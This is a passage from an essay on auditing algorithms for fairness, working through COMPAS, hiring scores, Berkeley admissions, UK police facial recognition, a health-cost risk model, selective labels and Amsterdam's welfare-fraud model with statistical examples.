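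Hellman favours the ratio of false positives to false negatives. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate was 1.6 for Black defendants (45/28) and 0.5 for white defendants (23/48). Its mistakes tended to be calling Black defendants dangerous and white defendants safe. Someone might suspect that the court considers it worse to detain an innocent white person than an innocent Black person.

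Infra-marginality can explain such a difference without any unfairness. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1 although nobody has done anything unfair. Hellman's position allows for this because it treats the difference only as a reason to suspect unfairness. The data behind the score may be biased, or the tool may add to the effects of an earlier injustice. An auditor who finds such a difference would have to check for both.

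The sharp division between belief and action is less convincing, because judges act on what they believe. If a score of 8 overstates one group's risk, as COMPAS scores do for women, applying the same cut-off to everyone will harm that group.

Hellman's main remedy is to make the model more accurate overall, using race if necessary, because an input such as unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. Hellman argues that American law permits this use of race more often than developers assume. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives some mathematical support for pursuing accuracy. It proves that on well-behaved data, a more accurate classifier comes closer, within a certain margin, to holding everyone to a single threshold of true risk. But the experiment with degraded scores showed that more accuracy doesn't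 necessarily shrink the gap in error rates until prediction is nearly perfect.

### What the errors cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel would start from the costs of a decision instead of a fairness criterion. Let *c* be the cost of detaining someone and *b* the benefit of preventing a crime. Detaining a person with risk *r* brings an expected benefit of *r* × *b*, so it is worthwhile if

*r* ≥ *c*/*b*

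If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the threshold for detaining someone is a 50 per cent risk. If it is worth four times the cost, the threshold is 25 per cent. As long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best policy is to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to all groups.

Insisting on equal error rates therefore leads to worse decisions. For violent crime in Broward County, with an ideal threshold of 25 per cent, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The paper prints them in the opposite order, but only this order would narrow the gap, and it fits the paper's discussion.) The court would detain white defendants whose risk doesn't justify it and release some Black defendants whose risk is above 25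 per cent. Because violent crime mostly happens within communities, other Black people would bear much of the harm from those releases.

This argument assumes that decisions do equal harm in each group. If detention does more damage in one group, for example because more of its members would lose their jobs, a single threshold would be unfair to that group, which should have a higher one. A lender might also set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such exceptions but don't think equal error rates would be a good guide to making them.

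The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the example with groups E and F, the single threshold minimises total harm, but 33 per cent of the innocent people in group E go to jail, compared with 14 per cent in group F. The least harmful way to equalise these rates is to release 57 of the 100 high-risk people in group E. That would free 23 people who would not have reoffended and allow 34 more crimes. If a crime does twice as much harm as a detention, total harm rises by the equivalent of about 11 detentions. Someone who cares only about the total would reject this change, but someone who thinks innocent people in both groups should run the same risk of jail might readily accept it.

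## How thresholds, pooling and small groups change the result

After choosing a measure of fairness, an auditor still has to decide which cases to pool, which step of a process to examine and which cut-off to use. In several audits of deployed systems, the same data passed or failed the fairness test depending on these choices.

### Pooling different jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

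With all jobs pooled, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White candidates and 52.5 per cent from Black candidates. The impact ratio was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, and counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 136 (17.6 per cent) showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

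A group's pooled selection rate *S* is an average over jobs:

*S* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the share of the group's applications that go to job *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the share of those that succeed. Gaps in different jobs can cancel out in this sum. In Bommasani and colleagues' analogy, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall rates. Even sorting the positions into broad occupations hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.80, for both Black and Asian applicants.

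The American guidelines apply the comparison to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues consider a pooled comparison improper, or at least incomplete, for a vendor with many clients. But New York City's rules appear to let an audit combine data from different employers. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether the models picked good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

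### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Even if no model favoured anyone, 772 significance tests could produce a few dozen false alarms. The Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value (the probability that chance alone produces a gap at least this large) below about 0.00006, so it would miss many real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the positions flagged. For *m* tests and a limit of 5 per cent, it works as follows:

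1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th one with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the last *p*-value that is at or below its limit, and flag that position and all those before it.

Suppose ten positions have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03, 0.04 and four above 0.2. Six are below 0.05. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the first four are within their limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, but the fifth exceeds its limit of 0.025 and the rest also exceed theirs, so the correction flags four positions. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.005 for every test, would flag two.

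The limits are set this way because a cut-off of *t* lets through at most about *m* × *t* false alarms. If it flags *k* positions, false alarms make up at most *mt*/*k* of them, which is within 5 per cent as long as *t* is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*.

After this correction, 82 positions (10.6 per cent) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Perhaps four of these would be false alarms, or slightly more, because the researchers compared each group with the one selected at the highest rate, which depends partly on chance. The 82 positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended Black candidates at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact after correction.

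The corrected figure is better for judging the vendor as a whole. A regulator investigating one employer over one job runs only one test, so Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement. I would still use the corrected figure if the regulator picked that employer because its gap stood out among hundreds.

Testing each position separately doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

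### When splitting makes a gap disappear

Splitting the data can also have the opposite effect. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a much larger share of its male applicants for graduate study than of its female ones. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
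| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Total | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.68. Within departments, the only ratio below 0.80 is in department A, where men had the lower rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data can vanish or reverse when the data are split into groups. It happened because 93 per cent of the women, but 49 per cent of the men, applied to departments C to F, which rejected most applicants. The Berkeley gap came mainly from the weights *w*ⱼ in the formula for pooled rates, whereas the pymetrics gaps were in the success rates *s*ⱼ.

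Splitting the data by department makes sense for checking whether admissions committees treated men and women alike, because each department made its own decisions and applicants chose where to apply. It doesn't show whether the university as a whole treated women fairly. A university could offer few places in the subjects that women tend to choose, and schools could have discouraged girls from taking the mathematics that other subjects require.

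Splitting the data by a variable is misleading when the decision-maker controls that variable. If an employer steers women into badly paid jobs and an auditor then compares pay within each job, the results won't show the steering. Splitting by a proxy such as postcode can hide discrimination in the same way. An auditor who tries enough splits will probably also find one that gives a convenient answer, so it is best to choose and justify the splits before looking at the results.

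### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

Pooling can also hide what happens at separate stages of a process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment service, using about 497,000 records of candidates paired with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Analysts at the service search a commercial platform for suitable candidates and send employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm with a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that such systems need broader and more continuous evaluation.

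Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93 per cent of men's. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
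| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

An audit that looked only at the overall result, as American agencies normally do first, would have stopped before reaching this table.

The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs is just below the 0.80 limit. Its *p*-value is below 0.001, so it would survive a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. However, this test only shows that the two rates differ, not that the true ratio is below 0.80. The salary figures also seem to cover only part of the data, because men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89 per cent was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. Many records presumably had no salary. The hiring figures may be incomplete too, because the service did not systematically collect results from employers.

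The process itself also partly determines salary, because analysts match candidates to vacancies. Vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, with a gap in 15 of 20 sectors. Comparing shortlists within a salary band doesn't test this matching, so the ratio of 1.010 for low-paid jobs doesn't show that the service treated women equally. The records contain no work experience or skills, and Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of any gap came from the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates.

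The result also depends on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also rose, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87 assuming equal numbers of men and women.

### One algorithm at five thresholds

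Police in Britain search about 19 million photographs of people in custody for faces from CCTV or phone footage. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns candidates who score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports a government-commissioned test of the algorithm with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

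The false positive identification rate is how often a search returns a candidate when the person isn't in the database. The true positive identification rate is how often a search returns the right person when they are in it.

| Threshold | False: White | False: Asian | False: Black | True: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 99.0% |
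| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |

An auditor who set the threshold at 0.90 could report no gap in false positive rates between Black and white people. At 0.80, the rate is more than 100 times as high for Black people as for white people, a gap of about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, it is only 4.4 times as high, but the gap grows to 39 percentage points.

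A fixed difference in scores is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the scores of the best wrong match in each search follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on 0.65 in one group and 0.70 in another. A threshold of 0.80 is three standard deviations above the first centre and two above the second, so 0.13 per cent of searches in the first group and 2.3 per cent in the second return a wrong candidate, a ratio of 17. At 0.70, the rates are 16 and 50 per cent, a ratio of about 3. At 0.90, both rates are so low that a test with a few thousand searches would probably find no errors. The difference in scores is the same at all three thresholds, but the threshold determines how much of it appears as errors.

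Raising the threshold shifts the gap between groups from false matches to missed matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 97.9 per cent of searches for Asian people, 91.3 per cent for white people and 86.9 per cent for Black people.

False matches pose the greatest risk to people in the database, who could become suspects. Falsely matched people usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated that if search pictures followed the national pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they accounted for only about 1 per cent of arrests. The real figure could differ because the test database contained equal numbers from each group.

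### The dispute over the police setting

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these tests acknowledges that, at the setting police use, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It doesn't give the setting, but it reports that the algorithm finds over 99 per cent of true matches there, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

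Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

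Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of true matches, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly taken from the front. Blurred CCTV pictures probably give lower scores even for the right person, so the police may have lost many more useful leads than the laboratory result suggests. But most of the lost matches may have been wrong. The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match before anyone acts on it.

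The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement algorithm, which can run without significant demographic variation at some settings, and planned to test it in early 2026. The old algorithm was not the latest from its supplier, Cognitec. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-affected group fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent between 2018 and 2024.

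In November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog and new legal safeguards (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The same month, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators didn't know a match is only a lead, and that some did too little to confirm it, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

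### Intersectional subgroups

An intersectional subgroup combines two or more attributes, such as race and sex. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people overall, but 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Comparing only races, or only sexes, would not have revealed that nearly all the false positives for Black people involved women.

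Splitting applicants into more groups also creates apparent gaps by chance, especially in impact ratios, because these compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose there are eight groups of 30 applicants, all with a true selection rate of 50 per cent. The highest observed rate will be about 63 per cent on average, and a group at exactly 50 per cent will then have a ratio of 0.79 and fail the four-fifths rule. This may partly explain why the average ratio in the pymetrics data was 0.96 for White applicants, but only 0.92 for White men and 0.91 for White women.

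### What 285 records can establish

In Barcelona, analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.51 per cent of cases, compared with 11.89 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.295. The gap looks real, but its size is very uncertain because the non-binary rate comes from only 10 shortlistings in 285 records. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 1.9 to 6.3 per cent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.53.

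Even this range is probably too narrow. The 285 records appear to be pairs of candidates and vacancies, so the same person can appear more than once, and someone who misses one shortlist is likely to miss others for the same reason. If the records are only as informative as 75 independent ones, the interval widens to about 1 to 10 per cent, and a ratio above 0.80 becomes possible.

Galdón-Clavell also reports that the service forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This is very weak evidence of bias, because the service forwarded only 0.518 per cent of Spanish candidates. At that rate, a group with 285 records would have a 23 per cent chance of having nobody forwarded.

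Before starting, an auditor can calculate how many cases are needed to detect a gap of a given size. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. When a small group is compared with a very large one, 80 per cent power at the usual significance level requires roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

cases in the small group, where *p* is the large group's rate and *d* the gap. If the true ratio were 0.80, non-binary candidates would have a shortlisting rate of 9.5 per cent, so *d* would be 0.024 and the auditor would need about 1,450 independent records. With 285, the test would detect the gap only about a fifth of the time.

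### Passing because the test is small

Low power is a particular problem when a system passes unless someone finds a significant gap. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests a system that Essex Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. In the test, 401 volunteers each walked past cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55 on the product's own scale, the software gave seven false alerts involving three people. The rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. The differences between groups were not significant, and the laboratory classed the system as equitable at this threshold.

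With so few false alerts, the test could hardly have found a difference between the groups. None of the 168 white volunteers triggered a false alert, but when an event occurs in none of *n* cases, its true rate can still be as high as about 3/*n*, here 1.8 per cent of people. One of the 60 Black women triggered a false alert, or 1.7 per cent. These results are compatible with equal rates and also with a large gap. A correction for multiple tests, which the laboratory did not apply, would have made the test even easier to pass. Requiring evidence that the gap is below a set limit would be more informative, because a test could then not pass just by having few participants.

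At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences between ethnic groups became significant. The laboratory considered a significant difference acceptable if even the worst-affected group had fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people scanned, so the verdict depended on the length of the watchlist. The laboratory had used a list of 180,000 faces, and it assumed that a list a tenth as long would produce a tenth as many false alerts. For Black women, the expected rate was above the limit with 18,000 faces on the list (2.7 per 1,000) and below it with 1,800 (0.27 per 1,000). A shorter list means fewer people are stopped by mistake, but it doesn't change how the rates compare between groups.

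Essex Police had also commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, and those results arrived first. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than others. The force paused its deployments until it had the laboratory's results, in which the difference was not significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force then chose a threshold of 55, citing "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". Yet both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men. In the laboratory's test, the recognition rate was 94 per cent for Black men and 86 per cent for white men, but the groups had only 51 and 86 people respectively.

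## Missing outcomes, misleading outcomes and unknown group membership

A larger test makes a comparison between groups more precise, but it can't correct faulty records. To compare errors, an auditor needs to know each person's true outcome and group. Organisations often record a convenient substitute for the outcome, record the outcome only for some people, or never ask about group membership.

### Cost in place of need

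American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm in one such product, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

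Patients with the same score should be about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The problem was the label. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, without using race as an input. Sicker people generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' biases also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

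To measure the effect on selection, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real model probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three new models, which differed only in what they predicted. These are the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

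| Model predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share.

### Why error rates measured against cost miss the problem

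The original algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who treated high cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong.

Suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 seriously ill people. Of these, 90 in group A and 60 in group B have high costs, and nobody else does. A model that predicts cost perfectly flags exactly these people. Its true positive rate for high costs is 100 per cent and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, but it finds 90 per cent of the seriously ill people in group A and only 60 per cent in group B. More accurate cost predictions can't close this gap, because the model already makes no mistakes about cost.

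Comparing selection rates at the hospital would have been even more misleading, because the algorithm would have seemed to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. But they were much sicker on average, and even this higher rate was too low for their needs.

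The researchers found the problem because they had a second measure of the outcome, taken from diagnoses and laboratory tests. But its count of chronic conditions may still understate Black patients' needs, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit may simply certify an unequal policy if it begins after an organisation has chosen its target. They want audits to identify who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why the target represents the underlying goal.

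Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which makes the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other data to select patients. Doctors at the hospital had a say in who enrolled, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

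The maker also repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### Arrest in place of crime

Obermeyer and colleagues mention that policing also has this problem, because recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used figures that counted new arrests rather than new crimes.

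Suppose two groups of 1,000 people commit offences equally often, but police arrest half of the offenders in group A and only a quarter in group B. A model treats the groups identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders, flagged | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Others, flagged | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Flagged people arrested | 80 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value for offences | 160/240 = 67% | 160/240 = 67% |
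| Positive predictive value for arrests | 80/240 = 33% | 40/240 = 17% |

An auditor who relied on arrests would conclude that the model exaggerates the risk in group B. The obvious correction would be to flag fewer people in group B, which the police already watch less closely. Arrests are probably a better measure for violent crimes, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. But auditors rarely have an independent, accurate measure of offending to check arrests against.

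### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Suppose a bank's model handles 200 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 90 | 45 |
| Approved and defaulted | 10 | 5 |
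| Rejected | 100 | 150 |

In both groups, 90 per cent of approved applicants repaid, so an approval is equally reliable for each. But the auditor can't tell how many creditworthy applicants the model rejected. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the model approved every creditworthy applicant. If all of them would have repaid, it approved only 90 of 190 in group A (47 per cent) and 45 of 195 in group B (23 per cent). The true share in each group could be anywhere between these limits.

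A bank could assume that rejected applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with similar records. This assumption fails if a loan officer rejected people because of something that isn't in the records, such as an alarming answer in an interview.

**Random checks** avoid this assumption. Suppose the bank lends to a random fifth of the people it would otherwise reject, and 4 of 20 repay in group A and 18 of 30 in group B. This suggests that about 20 of the 100 rejected applicants in group A and 90 of the 150 in group B would have repaid. The model's true positive rate is then 90/110 = 82 per cent in group A and 45/135 = 33 per cent in group B. The samples are small, but allowing for chance, the rates would be roughly 68 to 92 per cent in group A and 28 to 41 per cent in group B, so the gap is clear.

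The bank must accept 28 defaults to learn this. Much of the burden of random fraud checks falls on the people selected, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong. The audit of Sweden's benefits model depended on such checks.

**Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers** requires no experiment if an organisation already assigns cases at random. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 50 of every 100 applicants, of whom 45 repay, and a lenient officer approves 80, of whom 66 repay. Because random assignment gives the two officers similar applicants, at least 66 of the strict officer's 100 applicants would have repaid if approved. At least 21 of the 50 applicants the strict officer rejected were therefore creditworthy.

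Nobody knows whether the 20 applicants the lenient officer rejected would have repaid, so between 66 and 86 of every 100 applicants are creditworthy. The strict officer's true positive rate is therefore between 52 per cent (45/86) and 68 per cent (45/66). Without the lenient officer's records, the range would be 47 to 100 per cent. An auditor can repeat the calculation for each group, but it doesn't work if lenient officers also offer easier terms, which would affect repayment.

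### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced both problems when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city shared its code and ran the reporters' tests on its own data.

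Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, closely related to the readable pneumonia model with its separate risk curves. It used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

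Anyone with the model could inspect its curves, but the curves couldn't show whether investigators had labelled people correctly. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Past investigations were also unrepresentative. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

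| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and 1.7 times as likely when only people who had done nothing wrong were counted.

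The two ratios differ because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications needed investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. A group with a higher base rate has fewer innocent people who could add to the third measure, so that measure would understate the harm if investigators were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as needing investigation. The false positive rate has a different weakness because it requires knowing which unflagged applications were in order. For those, the reporters had only caseworkers' judgement that no investigation was needed.

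The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city found that its caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. In an invented example, investigators labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. To bring both groups to 50 per cent, a developer can give each of these non-Western cases a weight of 50/60 = 0.83 and each of these Western cases a weight of 50/40 = 1.25. The remaining cases get weights of 1.25 if non-Western and 0.83 if Western. The model then trains on data in which nationality no longer predicts the label. This makes sense if the original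 difference came from biased investigators, but it introduces an error if the difference was real.

Reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

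The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias had reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but it was hardly any better at finding faulty applications.

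The model flagged too many people because faulty applications were much rarer in the pilot than in the training data, which made the threshold too low. The reporters found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. They give no significance tests, and the result of a test would depend on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the wrongful-flag rates were 15 per cent for men and 18.3 per cent for women, *z* would be about 1.8, just short of significance. With rates of 30 and 36.6 per cent, *z* would be 2.8, which is significant.

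Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023 and returned to screening by caseworkers, although the city had found in its own analysis that they were biased too. Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that by going back to caseworkers the city had also chosen a biased process.

### When nobody recorded the group

Amsterdam knew its applicants' nationality, but in the pymetrics hiring data, 59.8 per cent of applicants had no recorded race. Some employers may not have let the vendor ask, and some applicants presumably preferred not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues excluded these people from their group comparisons, and tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 of 1,746 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants.

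They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count the affected applicants with no recorded race or the positions they couldn't test. They are probably right about the total, but their estimate of the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low. People who state their race may also differ from those who don't, for example if applicants who fear discrimination leave the question blank.

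An auditor with names and addresses can try to infer race. A method common in American lending, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two kinds of census figures:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40 per cent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are White. Suppose 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents live in the applicant's area, compared with 1 in 10,000 of its White residents. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67 per cent. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames don't vary by area.

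### How wrong guesses change the gap

Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the groups are equally large and the auditor wrongly assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured approval rates are 57 and 48 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

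Real mistakes aren't random, because they depend on where people live, and that can also affect the outcome. Suppose the auditor knows how many members of each group applied from each part of a city, but not which applicants they were:

| Area | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 60 of 100 |
| South | 10 | 90 | 30 of 100 |

The simplest approach is to assign everyone to the larger group in their area. The approval rates are then 60 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The auditor can instead count each person in the north as 0.9 of a member of group A and 0.1 of a member of group B, and the reverse in the south. The rates are then 57 and 33 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

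The second result is correct if the lender treats both groups alike within each area. But if the lender prefers group A there, the true gap is larger, and the auditor can't detect this without knowing who belongs to which group.

### Reporting a range

Some methods avoid the guess by calculating every gap that is compatible with the records. If an area has *n* applicants, of whom *m* belong to group B, and the lender approves *k* of the *n*, the number of approved members of group B must be between

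max(0, *m* + *k* − *n*) and min(*m*, *k*)

In the south, the lender rejected 70 applicants. Even if all 70 belonged to group B, it must have approved at least 20 of the 90 group B applicants there, and it approved at most 30. In the north, it approved between 0 and 10 group B applicants. In total, it therefore approved 20 to 40 of the 100 applicants from group B and 50 to 70 of the 100 from group A.

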